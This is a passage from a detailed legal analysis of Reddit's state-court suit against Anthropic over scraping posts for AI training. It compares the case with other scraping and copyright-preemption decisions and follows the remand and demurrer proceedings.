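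*Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) supports him. Barnes & Noble cancelled Kevin Nguyen's online order for two heavily discounted tablets. When he sued, the company tried to send the case to arbitration under terms linked at the bottom of its web pages. The Ninth Circuit refused because a link on every page, even a conspicuous one close to the buttons a customer has to click, does not give constructive notice by itself. The site must also do something to alert customers to the terms or ask them to agree.

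But the court added that the result might have been different if Nguyen had actually known about the terms. Reddit can use that exception to distinguish its case from Nguyen's. The court also noted that judges had been more willing to enforce browsewraps against companies than against consumers, and Anthropic is a company.

### What happens when the visitor knows the terms

*Register.com v. Verio* (2004), decided by the Second Circuit in New York, is the leading example. Register.com sold internet domain names and had to let the public look up who owned them. Verio, which sold web hosting, used an automated program to collect new owners' details every day so it could market to them. Each lookup result came with terms forbidding the use of the data for mass marketing.

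Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms, because they appeared only after it had received the data. The court accepted that this might excuse somebody who looked up one name. It compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand and only then sees a sign giving the price. The visitor may have an excuse the first time, but not if he comes back every day for another apple and still won't pay. Verio kept taking the data even though, as it admitted, it knew the terms.

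Goldman lists this as an argument Reddit could make, though he thinks Reddit might have to amend its complaint first. The reasoning fits a crawler that returns repeatedly, but the facts match less well. Register.com showed Verio its terms with every reply, while a visitor to Reddit has to follow a link to read them. Anthropic also has made no admission like Verio's.

A few courts have gone further and held sophisticated businesses to a site's terms without proof that they had actual notice. McCarthy cites decisions from Indiana and New York, and one from Texas in which the defendant had similar terms on its own site. The Texas decision could be a problem for Anthropic, whose consumer terms restrict scraping of its own services. But according to McCarthy, no California court had adopted the reasoning in these cases when Reddit sued.

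### Can a bot agree for its operator?

Reddit alleges in its complaint that Anthropic accepted the terms whenever "it or its agents" visited the site, and names both ClaudeBot and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as agents. In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. A program is closer to a tool, and courts usually look at the person using it.

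California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a partial exception, because it recognizes contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no human looks at the terms. The obvious case is a shop whose stock system automatically orders more goods from a supplier's system, where both businesses have set up their programs to make deals. But the statute applies only to parties that have agreed to do business electronically, and Anthropic would say that it built ClaudeBot to fetch pages, not to enter into contracts. McCarthy says there is no California precedent for treating what a bot "knows" as its operator's knowledge.

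The tests for a conspicuous link are also awkward to apply to a bot. Courts ask about font size, colour and position because they assume a person is looking at a screen. A crawler receives the page's code, where a link at the bottom of the third column is as easy to find as the headline. It would be strange to hold Anthropic to the terms because its software can detect small print, and almost as strange to let it off because a person might have missed the link, when no person was reading the page.

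*Register.com* suggests a simpler approach. Verio's searches were automated too, and the court asked what Verio knew when it kept sending the program, not whether the program had agreed. Applying that test to Anthropic would mean asking what the people responsible for its crawler knew about Reddit's terms and whether they let it continue.

This approach could also help Anthropic. A party can agree by conduct only if it intends that conduct, and Anthropic said publicly in July 2024 that it had put Reddit on its block list. If that was true and the later visits came from a fault in the block, it's hard to treat them as acceptance of an offer. Reddit's contract claim is stronger if someone decided to keep crawling.

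### Reddit's four arguments about notice

In its July 2026 opposition to Anthropic's demurrer, Reddit argued that Anthropic had notice of the User Agreement because Anthropic's bots had scraped the agreement, Reddit had warned the company in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic staff had Reddit accounts, and the link to the agreement was prominent.

The warnings are easily the best of the four. A company that has been told that a site's terms forbid scraping has actual notice, so the position of the link no longer matters much. Reddit had already alleged in its motion to remand that it told Anthropic that scraping broke the User Agreement and that Anthropic continued. The motion takes this allegation from the complaint's section on interference with users' contracts, not its section on breach, and McCarthy saw no evidence in the complaint that Anthropic knew about the agreement. McCarthy (2024) writes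 in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that scrapers who knew a site's terms banned scraping and carried on have usually lost on contract claims.

Whether Reddit's messages gave Anthropic notice of the User Agreement depends largely on what they said and who received them. A message that quoted the agreement would be much stronger evidence of notice than a general demand to stop. A warning in 2023 can't give notice of terms in 2021, when Reddit says the training began, so Reddit would have to rely on its other three arguments for the earlier visits.

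A warning proves that Anthropic knew about the User Agreement, but Reddit must also show that Anthropic agreed to it. If Anthropic had replied that it did not accept the agreement and would keep reading public pages, it would not obviously have been a party to a contract. Under Reddit's own terms, people who don't agree must stay away, so Anthropic would have been an unwelcome visitor. Under *Register.com*, someone who keeps taking what is offered can't avoid the conditions by refusing them. A California judge could accept that reasoning, but might also think it makes the requirement of agreement mean very little.

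Staff accounts could show that Anthropic agreed to the terms, because opening one may have involved a click. Reddit would first have to show what the sign-up page looked like when the account was opened, since the wording of one button helped Chabolla win. It would then have to connect the account to the company. Under section 1 of the User Agreement, a person who accepts on behalf of a business promises that she has authority to do so, but only the business can give her that authority. An engineer who joined to discuss gardening has probably bound only herself. An account opened to buy advertising for Anthropic, or one used by the people running the crawler, would help Reddit much more.

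If Anthropic's bots scraped the User Agreement, Anthropic would have had a copy. That wouldn't show that anyone there had read it, because a company that collects billions of documents for training doesn't read them all. The copy would matter more if an employee had opened it, for instance when deciding which websites the crawler should visit. Anthropic's internal records may show whether anybody did.

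The prominence of the link is the weakest argument. Even if a judge thought the link was easier to find than Goldman did, *Nguyen* would require more than a prominent link. A California trial judge doesn't have to follow *Nguyen*, because state courts have final authority over state contract law. But *Sellers v. JustAnswer* (2021), a California appeals court decision on which the Ninth Circuit now relies, also puts the burden on the website's owner to alert people to its terms.

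### Why Meta lost a similar case

Meta lost its scraping suit against Bright Data, an Israeli data-collection business, even though the two had a contract, because Meta's terms did not cover what Bright Data had done. Bright Data had opened corporate accounts on Facebook and Instagram and accepted the terms of both, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*. In December 2022, Meta told it to stop scraping. Bright Data closed its accounts and said that doing so had ended the contracts.

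In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook "uses" it by sending a request to its servers, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in San Francisco disagreed. He found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and held that scraping public pages while logged out did not break Meta's terms, before or after Bright Data closed its accounts.

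Judge Chen took "user" to mean an account holder because Facebook had known how to cover people without accounts and had later removed the words that did so. Its 2009 terms applied to visitors "whether or not you are a registered member", and McCarthy thought the deletion of that clause was the most persuasive evidence. Chen added that Bright Data wasn't "using" Facebook in the relevant sense even while it had accounts, because it kept them for marketing and scraped separately. He also refused to enforce a ban on scraping that was meant to last forever after an account closed.

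| | Meta's terms, as Judge Chen read them | Reddit's User Agreement, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Account holders | Anyone "accessing or using" the site |
| Visitors without an account | Not covered, since Facebook removed its 2009 clause | Covered by the acceptance clause |
| Automated collection | Banned for users | Crawling allowed within robots.txt, scraping banned without written consent |
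| Scraping public pages while logged out | Not a breach | A breach, if the visitor is a party to the agreement |

Reddit's acceptance clause closely resembles the one Facebook removed, so Anthropic can't easily repeat Bright Data's main argument against Meta. A week after the ruling in that case, Quinn Emanuel's *What Does The Meta v. Bright Data Summary Judgment Ruling Mean* (2024) pointed out that the decision depended on Meta's wording and that Meta could try to rewrite its terms. The law firm now represents Reddit.

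Broad wording only helps show whom the terms are meant to cover. Even if Reddit wrote that the User Agreement binds everyone, it would still need each person's agreement. The law firm's note also quotes a line less helpful to Reddit, that people who don't subscribe to Meta's services "do not see the Terms and cannot be bound thereby". Anthropic can use that reasoning against any website that relies on a link few visitors will read.

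Unlike Meta, Reddit has yet to prove that a contract exists, but its terms cover logged-out scraping, which Meta's did not. The staff accounts could therefore help Reddit more than Bright Data's accounts helped Meta. A single account opened with Anthropic's authority could bind the company to terms that cover every kind of access, including by a bot that never logs in. Anthropic would answer, as Bright Data did, that the account had nothing to do with the scraping. That answer worked against Meta's terms because they were written for "users", and it may not work as well against Reddit's.

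Meta dropped its case the next month, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Judge Chen had remarked that Meta "left the gate open" by not putting everything behind a password. Goldman asked whether a robots.txt file or a block on a scraper's IP addresses would have closed it. Reddit says it did something close to this. Reddit could remove most of the doubt about whether its User Agreement binds future scrapers by requiring every visitor to open an account and click to accept it. But it would then lose many of the people who arrive from a search engine, read one thread and leave, along with the ad revenue they bring.

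## How does the ruling compare with other decisions on scraping and copyright?

Judge Thompson's ruling is consistent with several earlier decisions that let companies enforce rules about bots and access. It is harder to reconcile with decisions on unjust enrichment, including a Ninth Circuit decision that she cited on a different point. It also doesn't address the objection that defeated much of the social network X's scraping suit in 2024. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed two of Reddit's state-law claims against other companies, although Judge Thompson had allowed similar claims to proceed.

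### Courts that enforced the terms

Many of the decisions on Reddit's side build on *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a dispute about telephone listings. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 directories into a database. It sold the database on CD-ROM to consumers for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use, and it appeared on screen whenever he ran the program.

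The trial judge ruled for Zeidenberg on summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed. It assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still held that section 301 did not block ProCD's contract claim, because a contract binds only the people who make it. Someone who found the disc in the street, for example, would not have agreed to the contract and could have used the listings freely.

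ProCD's business resembled Reddit's. ProCD charged ordinary people little and commercial users more for the same information, and needed a contract to keep the two groups apart. But Zeidenberg had bought a product, seen the licence repeatedly and could have returned the disc for a refund. The court also declined to hold that everything called a contract falls outside section 301.

In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), Judge Charles Breyer reached a similar result for scraping. 3Taps copied Craigslist's adverts as they appeared and supplied them to other companies, including PadMapper, which showed flats for rent on a map. Craigslist told 3Taps in writing to stay off its site and blocked 3Taps's internet addresses, but 3Taps allegedly got back in through other addresses.

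3Taps asked the judge to dismiss Craigslist's contract claim as preempted, but he refused because Craigslist's terms governed "access to and permissible uses of" its website, a phrase Reddit quotes in its motion. This is the closest precedent for Judge Thompson's reasoning on contract, since it comes from the same federal district and concerns similar terms. Reddit, like Craigslist, also alleges that it warned the scraper and that the bots got around its limits. Craigslist and 3Taps settled in 2015, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

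In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not displace a ban on bots. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, and the game's maker, Blizzard, accused MDY of interfering with players' contracts. The ban had little to do with copying, so the decision helps Reddit more on automated access than on the use of its posts for training.

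Reddit also quotes *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), in which a federal judge in Virginia found a claim over a ban on scraping "qualitatively different from a claim for copyright infringement". Cvent still lost its contract claim because the judge found that it had not alleged enough to show that Eventbrite had notice of the terms. Reddit faces the same difficulty with its User Agreement.

### When a website's terms forbid copying

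*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) began much like Reddit's case but ended the opposite way. Genius runs a website where people transcribe song lyrics. It licensed the lyrics from music publishers and did not own the copyright in them. Google showed lyrics in boxes at the top of its search results, and Genius suspected that some came from its site. To check, Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its transcriptions that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the same pattern appeared in Google's boxes.

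Genius sued Google and its lyrics supplier, LyricFind, in New York state court, with claims including breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The defendants moved the case to federal court, citing complete preemption, and Genius asked the judge to send it back. In 2020, the judge refused and dismissed the case in the same ruling. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

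Genius argued that its terms of service gave it a contract claim that copyright owners do not have. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the promise Genius wanted to enforce was essentially a promise not to reproduce its content. A California court following *Kabehie* would probably also refuse to enforce that promise. Reddit's User Agreement also has rules on automated access, so Reddit could win on those even under the Second Circuit's approach. Its ban on commercial use is more likely to fail, since Genius's terms had one too.

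Reddit says in its motion that "nearly every federal court of appeals with a published opinion" has let contract claims survive. The word "published" excludes *ML Genius*, which the Second Circuit decided in a summary order that doesn't bind later judges as a full opinion would. Reddit's statement is therefore compatible with the decision, but a reader of the motion would not learn that an appeals court had recently held that copyright law displaced a contract claim based on a website's terms.

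### X and the private copyright system

In 2023, X sued Bright Data, the data-collection company that Meta was also suing, for scraping public posts from X and selling them. X's claims included breach of contract, tortious interference, trespass to chattels and unfair competition, as did Reddit's two years later. Judge William Alsup, another federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint in May 2024.

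He treated access to X separately from the copying and sale of posts. X could in principle sue over access, but it had not alleged enough facts to suggest that Bright Data's bots had impaired its servers. He held that X could not use state law at all against the copying and sale.

Judge Alsup relied on conflict preemption, not section 301. An extra element, such as a promise or a false statement, can save a claim under section 301. But under conflict preemption the judge asks how a win for the plaintiff would affect the federal copyright system, so an extra element doesn't help much if the result would still obstruct Congress's aims.

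X's users own their posts and have given X a non-exclusive licence. Judge Alsup objected that X was trying to control who else could copy the posts, as if it owned them. X's terms also made no allowance for fair use, and they restricted the copying of facts and other material that Congress had left free to everyone. He thought enforcing the terms would give X a private copyright system that competed with the public one.

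Every part of that objection could apply to Reddit. Its users also own their posts, its licence is also non-exclusive, and its terms have no exception for copying that would be fair use. Judge Alsup also remarked that X was happy for others to copy its users' posts as long as it got paid. Anthropic can say the same of Reddit, which licenses posts to Google and OpenAI. Reddit has a better answer than X because it requires its licensees to honour deletions, but that requirement explains only part of what it sells.

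Judge Thompson decided whether Reddit's claims belonged in federal court, while Judge Alsup decided whether X's could succeed. She didn't have to decide whether he was right about conflict preemption, because conflict preemption can't justify removal. A judge could agree with both rulings, send Reddit's case back to state court and still expect Reddit to lose much of it there.

In November 2024, Judge Alsup let X proceed with more detailed allegations that scraping had strained its servers, but he still rejected its claims over the copying and sale of posts. Bright Data then accused X of breaking antitrust law. According to Law360's *X Loses Bid To Toss Data Scraper's Antitrust Counterclaims*, a federal judge largely refused to dismiss those accusations. X therefore has to defend its own conduct in a suit it started. Any platform that controls a large collection of public posts and charges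 for access to them faces the same risk.

### The other half of *Best Carpet Values*

Judge Thompson cited the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024) to show that Reddit's content is the kind of material copyright covers. According to Rijo, she quoted its line that "[c]ommercial websites are copyrightable". But the Ninth Circuit also held in that case that copyright law displaced a state-law claim for unjust enrichment.

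The plaintiffs were businesses whose websites were partly covered by a banner with links to other sites when people opened them in Google's search app on Android phones. The businesses said Google was using their pages as free advertising space. They sued for trespass to chattels and for unjust enrichment, which they also described as an implied contract. The trial judge let the claims proceed, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an early appeal on the legal questions.

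Google won on both claims. The Ninth Circuit rejected the trespass claim because the businesses had no property right in the copy of a web page that appears on somebody else's phone. It also held that section 301 displaced the unjust enrichment claim, because the businesses were trying to control how others displayed their websites, which copyright law already governs.

The trespass holding does little to weaken Reddit's trespass claim, because Reddit complains about its own servers, not about copies on other people's screens. The unjust enrichment holding is more difficult for Reddit because, like the businesses, it wants payment for a benefit the defendant took from its website without asking. A federal trial judge in California has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so Judge Thompson needed a reason to treat Reddit's claim differently.

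The two cases may have come out differently because of what the companies were accused of doing. Google had not bypassed any safeguards or misrepresented what it was doing, and nobody said it had broken the websites' terms. Judge Thompson relied on allegations that Anthropic had done these things. However, neither Loeb & Loeb nor Crowell & Moring mentions the Ninth Circuit's preemption holding when summarizing her reasoning on unjust enrichment, and Reddit's motion does not list the Ninth Circuit case among its authorities.

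If the order doesn't address the holding in *Best Carpet Values*, that is a gap, but it affects only the unjust enrichment claim, one of five. The holding doesn't count against claims based on an actual agreement, a privacy promise to users or a false statement. *Best Carpet Values* also concerned ordinary preemption, so Judge Thompson could have followed it on unjust enrichment and still sent the case back for lack of complete preemption. Instead, she found that section 301 did not reach the unjust enrichment claim at all, and *Best Carpet Values* makes that finding doubtful.

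Judges have also rejected unjust enrichment claims over AI training specifically. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) rejected one that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) writes that the ruling confirmed earlier opinions that copyright law preempts unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models. Ziff Davis still had a copyright infringement claim against OpenAI, whereas Reddit has none against Anthropic.

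### Reddit's other case

Reddit's October 2025 suit against Perplexity, SerpApi and others is in the same Manhattan court. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after it told Perplexity to stop taking its data. The defendants allegedly took short extracts of Reddit posts from Google's search results rather than from Reddit's site.

Google protects its results with SearchGuard, a system meant to let people in and keep bots out. It can make a visitor's browser run a small program, or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. SerpApi allegedly got past it by using proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from, and by making its requests look like those of an ordinary browser. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's service to find Reddit extracts and use them in its answers. Like Genius, Reddit set a trap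 by publishing a test post that could be found only through Google's results, and the post's content appeared in Perplexity.

Reddit's main claims rested on section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. That section prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. Reddit also brought claims under New York law for unfair competition, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) argued that the Copyright Act preempted these three state-law claims and that they also failed on their merits.

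In the SerpApi case, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on 31 July 2026 to keep most of the DMCA claims and dismiss those for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. According to Loeb & Loeb's account of the ruling, SerpApi had argued that only copyright owners could sue, but the judge disagreed because the DMCA lets "any person injured" bring a case. Reddit can therefore sue under the DMCA even though it couldn't sue over its users' copyrights, which it doesn't own. Reddit could also point to tens of thousands of posts and comments that it had written and owned.

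The judge accepted several other arguments that Reddit may want to use again. He thought it plausible that Reddit had lost profits, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. He also took seriously the harm to Reddit's reputation if deleted posts about subjects such as addiction or fertility continued to circulate. Neither finding binds a California court, and both concerned only whether Reddit's allegations were enough for the case to continue.

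SerpApi argued that SearchGuard could not be controlling access because any person could read the same results. Judge Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for the people who live there. He dismissed one DMCA claim, about tools for defeating copy protection, because SearchGuard keeps bots away from the results but doesn't limit what anyone does with the text afterwards.

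Google had just lost a similar suit over the same system. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) reported on 22 July that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, had dismissed Google's DMCA claims. She gave Google 21 days to try again if it could show that copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. According to Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi’s Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, the rulings differed because Google had said only that it had licences to display content, while Reddit described a contract with Google that prohibited particular uses of its data. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with clearly written data licences may find it easier to bring such claims.

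### Why Reddit got different answers

Reddit used the California ruling to defend its New York claims. In a brief filed on 17 April 2026, less than three weeks after the remand, Reddit (2026) cited Judge Thompson's order to argue that bypassing technical safeguards and making misrepresentations are extra elements. Judge Engelmayer was not persuaded that circumvention made either claim different in kind from a copyright claim.

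The two rulings conflict only on unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit did not sue SerpApi or Perplexity for breach of contract, trespass or interference with its users' contracts, so the New York court did not rule on the claims where Judge Thompson's reasoning is strongest.

Some of the difference comes from the facts. In the case before Judge Engelmayer, the extracts came from Google's pages, so Reddit could not say that the scraping had used its servers or that the defendants had accepted its User Agreement by visiting its site. Reddit alleged both against Anthropic, and also alleged that Anthropic had made a false public statement. Without those allegations, the California case would be close to Judge Engelmayer's, with a company accused of getting past a barrier and profiting from the text behind it.

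State law explains more of the difference on unfair competition. In California, Reddit's claim can rest on the alleged trespass and interference. New York's unfair competition rule is judge-made and mainly forbids taking the benefit of someone else's work in bad faith. When that work is text, a claim under the rule is much harder to distinguish from a copyright claim.

The judges seem simply to have disagreed about unjust enrichment. Judge Thompson counted the alleged bypassing of safeguards towards an extra element, and Judge Engelmayer did not. Judge Engelmayer's view fits better with appeals court decisions, since the Second Circuit found an unjust enrichment claim preempted in *Briarpatch* and the Ninth Circuit did the same in *Best Carpet Values*.

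The judge let the conspiracy claim continue because the defendants' alleged agreement to get past SearchGuard was an extra element, even though getting past SearchGuard was not enough to save the other two claims. The likely explanation for the difference is that a conspiracy claim depends on the wrong the parties agreed to commit. Here that wrong was a DMCA violation, which is complete once somebody bypasses the barrier, whether or not they copy anything. Unjust enrichment depends instead on the benefit, which came from the text.

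Reddit also had to describe itself differently in the two courts. It says its case against Anthropic has nothing to do with copyright. In New York, Reddit needed copyrighted works for its DMCA claims, and it accepted in its brief that its content is within the subject matter of copyright. It also said there that SerpApi's tools let people "infringe Reddit's and its users' copyrights". Reddit can sue different companies under different laws without contradicting itself, but that quotation could help Anthropic.

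Reddit could have tried a DMCA claim against Anthropic too. Because the DMCA is a federal law, Anthropic could then have moved the case to federal court without arguing preemption. The claim would also have needed more than robots.txt, since Judge Stein held in the Ziff Davis case that ignoring such a file is not circumvention. Reddit's own brief quotes his opinion to distinguish SearchGuard from measures that merely ask visitors to "keep off the grass". The limits Reddit places on requests from a single internet address might qualify, because they actually stop a bot.

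### Law, facts and stage

The table gives only the results on state-law claims. All the preemption arguments in it are under section 301 unless it says otherwise.

| Decision | What the defendant did | State-law claims | Type of preemption | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (7th Cir. 1996) | Resold phone listings from a consumer CD-ROM | Contract | Ordinary | Appeal from summary judgment | Not preempted |
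| *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (N.D. Cal. 2013) | Scraped and redistributed adverts | Contract | Ordinary | Motion to dismiss | Not preempted |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2d Cir. 2022) | Displayed lyrics transcribed on another site | Contract, unjust enrichment, unfair competition | Complete, then ordinary | Appeal from dismissal after removal | Preempted |
| *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (9th Cir. 2024) | Placed a banner over other companies' web pages | Unjust enrichment | Ordinary | Early appeal on a motion to dismiss | Preempted |
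| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (N.D. Cal. 2024) | Scraped and sold public posts | Contract, interference, trespass, unfair competition | Conflict | Motion to dismiss | Claims over copying and sale preempted |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (S.D.N.Y. 2025) | Trained AI models on articles | Unjust enrichment | Ordinary | Motion to dismiss | Preempted |
| *Reddit v. Anthropic* (N.D. Cal. 2026) | Allegedly scraped posts for AI training | All five | Complete, using the ordinary test | Motion to remand | Not preempted |
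| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (S.D.N.Y. 2026) | Allegedly took Reddit extracts from Google's results | Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, conspiracy | Ordinary | Motion to dismiss | Only conspiracy survived |

Only *ProCD* was decided on established facts. In the other cases, the judges worked from allegations, so a plaintiff that won had shown only that its claim could exist. Reddit won against Anthropic at an even earlier stage than most, and any doubt about federal jurisdiction counted in Reddit's favour. SerpApi and Perplexity did not face that rule in New York, because Reddit had chosen federal court itself.

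The facts matter most in the contract cases. 3Taps allegedly accessed Craigslist's site again after Craigslist had told it to stop and blocked it, while Genius mainly wanted to enforce a promise not to reproduce lyrics. A judge could apply the same legal test to both cases and reach the results the courts did. Reddit's User Agreement has terms on both access and reproduction, so each side can cite a precedent in its favour.

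The courts also disagree about the law itself. The Seventh and Ninth Circuits start from the position that contract claims usually survive section 301, while the Second Circuit looks more closely at what the contract forbids. Judge Alsup's use of conflict preemption is a bigger departure, because it could defeat a claim that would survive section 301 in every circuit. Other trial judges don't have to follow him, but the decisions that favour contracts mostly concerned section 301, so they don't directly refute his reasoning.

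The law on removal also depends on where a plaintiff sues. If Reddit had filed the same five claims in a New York state court, Anthropic could probably have used *Briarpatch* to move the case to federal court on the unjust enrichment claim alone.

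## What has happened since the case returned to state court?

Anthropic has asked the San Francisco court to dismiss Reddit's case, and Judge Harold Kahn heard arguments on that request on 12 August 2026. No ruling had become public by early December. The companies have reportedly also been arguing over who may see Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic is unlikely to return to federal court.

### Why the remand was probably final

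Under section 1447(d) of Title 28 of the US Code, a remand order generally "is not reviewable on appeal or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" also rule out indirect routes, such as asking an appeals court to order the trial judge to take the case back. Without this rule, the parties could spend years in the appeals courts before any court considered what the defendant had done.

The section has two exceptions, one for defendants who removed a case because they were acting for the federal government and one for certain civil rights cases. Anthropic relied on copyright preemption, which fits neither. Congress has also allowed some appeals in class actions, but Reddit is suing only for itself.

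In *Thermtron v. Hermansdorfer* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the bar on review covers only remands on grounds that Congress recognized, mainly a lack of jurisdiction or a mistake in the removal procedure. The Court therefore allowed review of a remand by a federal judge in Kentucky who had sent a case back because he was too busy to hear it. Judge Thompson sent Reddit's case back for lack of jurisdiction, so *Thermtron* doesn't help Anthropic.

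Showing that the judge was wrong wouldn't help Anthropic either. In *Powerex v. Reliant Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court can ask only whether a trial judge had a plausible basis for calling the problem one of jurisdiction. If so, the remand stands even if the judge misread the law. The judge's treatment of unjust enrichment in Reddit's case may well be mistaken, but that wouldn't have given the Ninth Circuit power to correct it.

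In *Carlsbad Technology v. HIF Bio* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed appeals when a federal judge has jurisdiction over state-law claims but chooses not to keep them. Anthropic couldn't appeal on that basis because Judge Thompson found that none of Reddit's claims was federal. If she had found one claim federal and returned the other four to state court as a matter of discretion, Anthropic could have asked the Ninth Circuit to review that choice.

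There is no sign that Anthropic tried to appeal. The deadline would normally have been 29 April 2026, 30 days after the entry of the order. Law360's list of its articles on the federal case, as it stood on 19 May, ends with a report of the remand on 31 March. That is weak evidence, since a news service can miss a filing, but Anthropic's decision to fight the claims in San Francisco in June also suggests that it did not appeal.

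Anthropic could remove the case to federal court again if a new development gave it grounds to do so. This would most likely happen if Reddit added a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which it also used against SerpApi and Perplexity. Anthropic would then have 30 days to remove the whole case, so Reddit has a good reason to leave that claim out.

The bar on appeals also affects how the law develops, because a defendant usually can't appeal a remand order, but a plaintiff whose case stays in federal court can eventually challenge that decision. The Second Circuit could consider removal in *ML Genius* because the trial judge had kept the case. The Ninth Circuit will probably have to wait for a federal judge in California to keep a similar case before it can decide whether the Copyright Act completely preempts state-law claims.

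### Does the state judge have to follow the federal one?

Judge Kahn doesn't have to agree with Judge Thompson about preemption. The best authority for this is *Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust* (2006), in which the Supreme Court considered almost the same situation under a different statute.

Investors had sued several mutual funds in Illinois state courts. The funds moved the cases to federal court, relying on a law that blocks some securities class actions brought under state law. A federal judge found that the law didn't apply and sent the cases back. The Supreme Court held that the funds could not appeal that decision, but added that the state court was "perfectly free to reject the remanding court's reasoning". The funds could therefore make the same argument as a defence in state court.

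Reddit's strongest response would be that the companies have already litigated this point. They filed briefs on the section 301 test, argued it at a hearing and received a reasoned answer on every claim. A court would normally be reluctant to let the loser start over. But under *Kircher*, a party shouldn't be bound in the next court by a finding it had no right to appeal. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about complete preemption in *Whitman v. Raley's* (1989), an employment case.

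California law gives Judge Kahn the same freedom. Under *People v. Bradley* (1969), the state's courts don't have to follow lower federal courts even on questions of federal law. *Kabehie*, a California appellate decision, therefore carries more authority in Judge Kahn's courtroom than Judge Thompson's order does.

Judge Thompson's remand order could influence Judge Kahn. It applied the section 301 test to the same complaint, and a busy trial judge may find it easier to adopt her reasoning than to write a different answer. But Bloomberg Government overstated the legal effect of her answer on preemption when it suggested, while the remand motion was pending, that it could determine the outcome of the whole case.

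### Anthropic's demurrer

The case resumed in San Francisco under its original number, CGC-25-625892, and Anthropic filed its demurrer in June 2026. MLex quoted Anthropic as arguing that Reddit's rights are "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act. This seems to combine the section 301 argument that Anthropic had lost before Judge Thompson with a second argument, probably conflict preemption, which had defeated much of X's suit against Bright Data. Judge Kahn may therefore have to answer a question Judge Thompson never reached.

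Anthropic may also have widened its challenge to include trespass to chattels, a claim it left out of its removal notice. Daily Journal describes the demurrer as directed at Reddit's state-law claims because they ultimately rest on copying. If that includes trespass to chattels, Anthropic now has to argue that this claim rests on copying too, which is its hardest argument to make.

Reddit filed its opposition on 17 July. It argued that its claims require more than copyright infringement does, and that Anthropic had notice of the User Agreement.

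Anthropic is better placed before Judge Kahn in one respect, because the federal rule that counted any doubt about jurisdiction against it no longer applies. But preemption is a defence, and under *Casterson v. Superior Court* (2002) a California judge can dismiss a claim on a defence at this stage only if the complaint itself shows that the defence necessarily defeats the claim.

California procedure also bars a defendant from using a demurrer to remove part of a claim, and this rule may matter more. If Judge Kahn decided that copyright law displaces the User Agreement's ban on commercial use but not its ban on overloading the site, the breach of contract claim would survive the demurrer because Reddit put both bans into that one claim. The unfair competition claim would also survive if just one of its three branches held up.

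Anthropic would then need another way to remove the weaker parts. In *PH II v. Superior Court* (1995), a California appeal court said that a defendant can use a motion to strike against a defective part of a claim. Such a motion could matter a great deal to Anthropic, because the demand for lost licence fees depends more on the commercial use of posts than on the load on Reddit's servers. Reddit could therefore defeat the demurrer on all five claims and still lose most of the money it seeks later in the case.

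### The August hearing

Many demurrer hearings last only minutes, so the nearly two hours Judge Kahn spent on this one suggest that he thought the question was difficult or important. Miller described the judge's questioning as intensive.

He seemed receptive to the argument that, besides scraping posts, Anthropic had violated Reddit's privacy policies and other obligations about the use of people's data.

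That argument mainly helps Reddit's interference claim and the part of the unfair competition claim that depends on it. The privacy policy is Reddit's promise to its users. Anthropic didn't make that promise, so it can't breach it.

A judge could agree that deleted posts deserve protection and still dismiss the unjust enrichment claim, as Judge Engelmayer did in New York less than two weeks before the hearing.

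It's also easy to read too much into a judge's questions. Judge Thompson issued a tentative ruling before her hearing, which was a reliable guide to her final order, but the published accounts of Judge Kahn's hearing give only an impression of how he reacted to one argument.

### Where is the ruling?

The August hearing is the last known event in the demurrer dispute. Rijo wrote on 26 September that Anthropic had not yet had to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits. That makes it less likely that Judge Kahn had rejected the demurrer by early September, because a defendant whose demurrer is rejected usually has to file an answer within about ten days.

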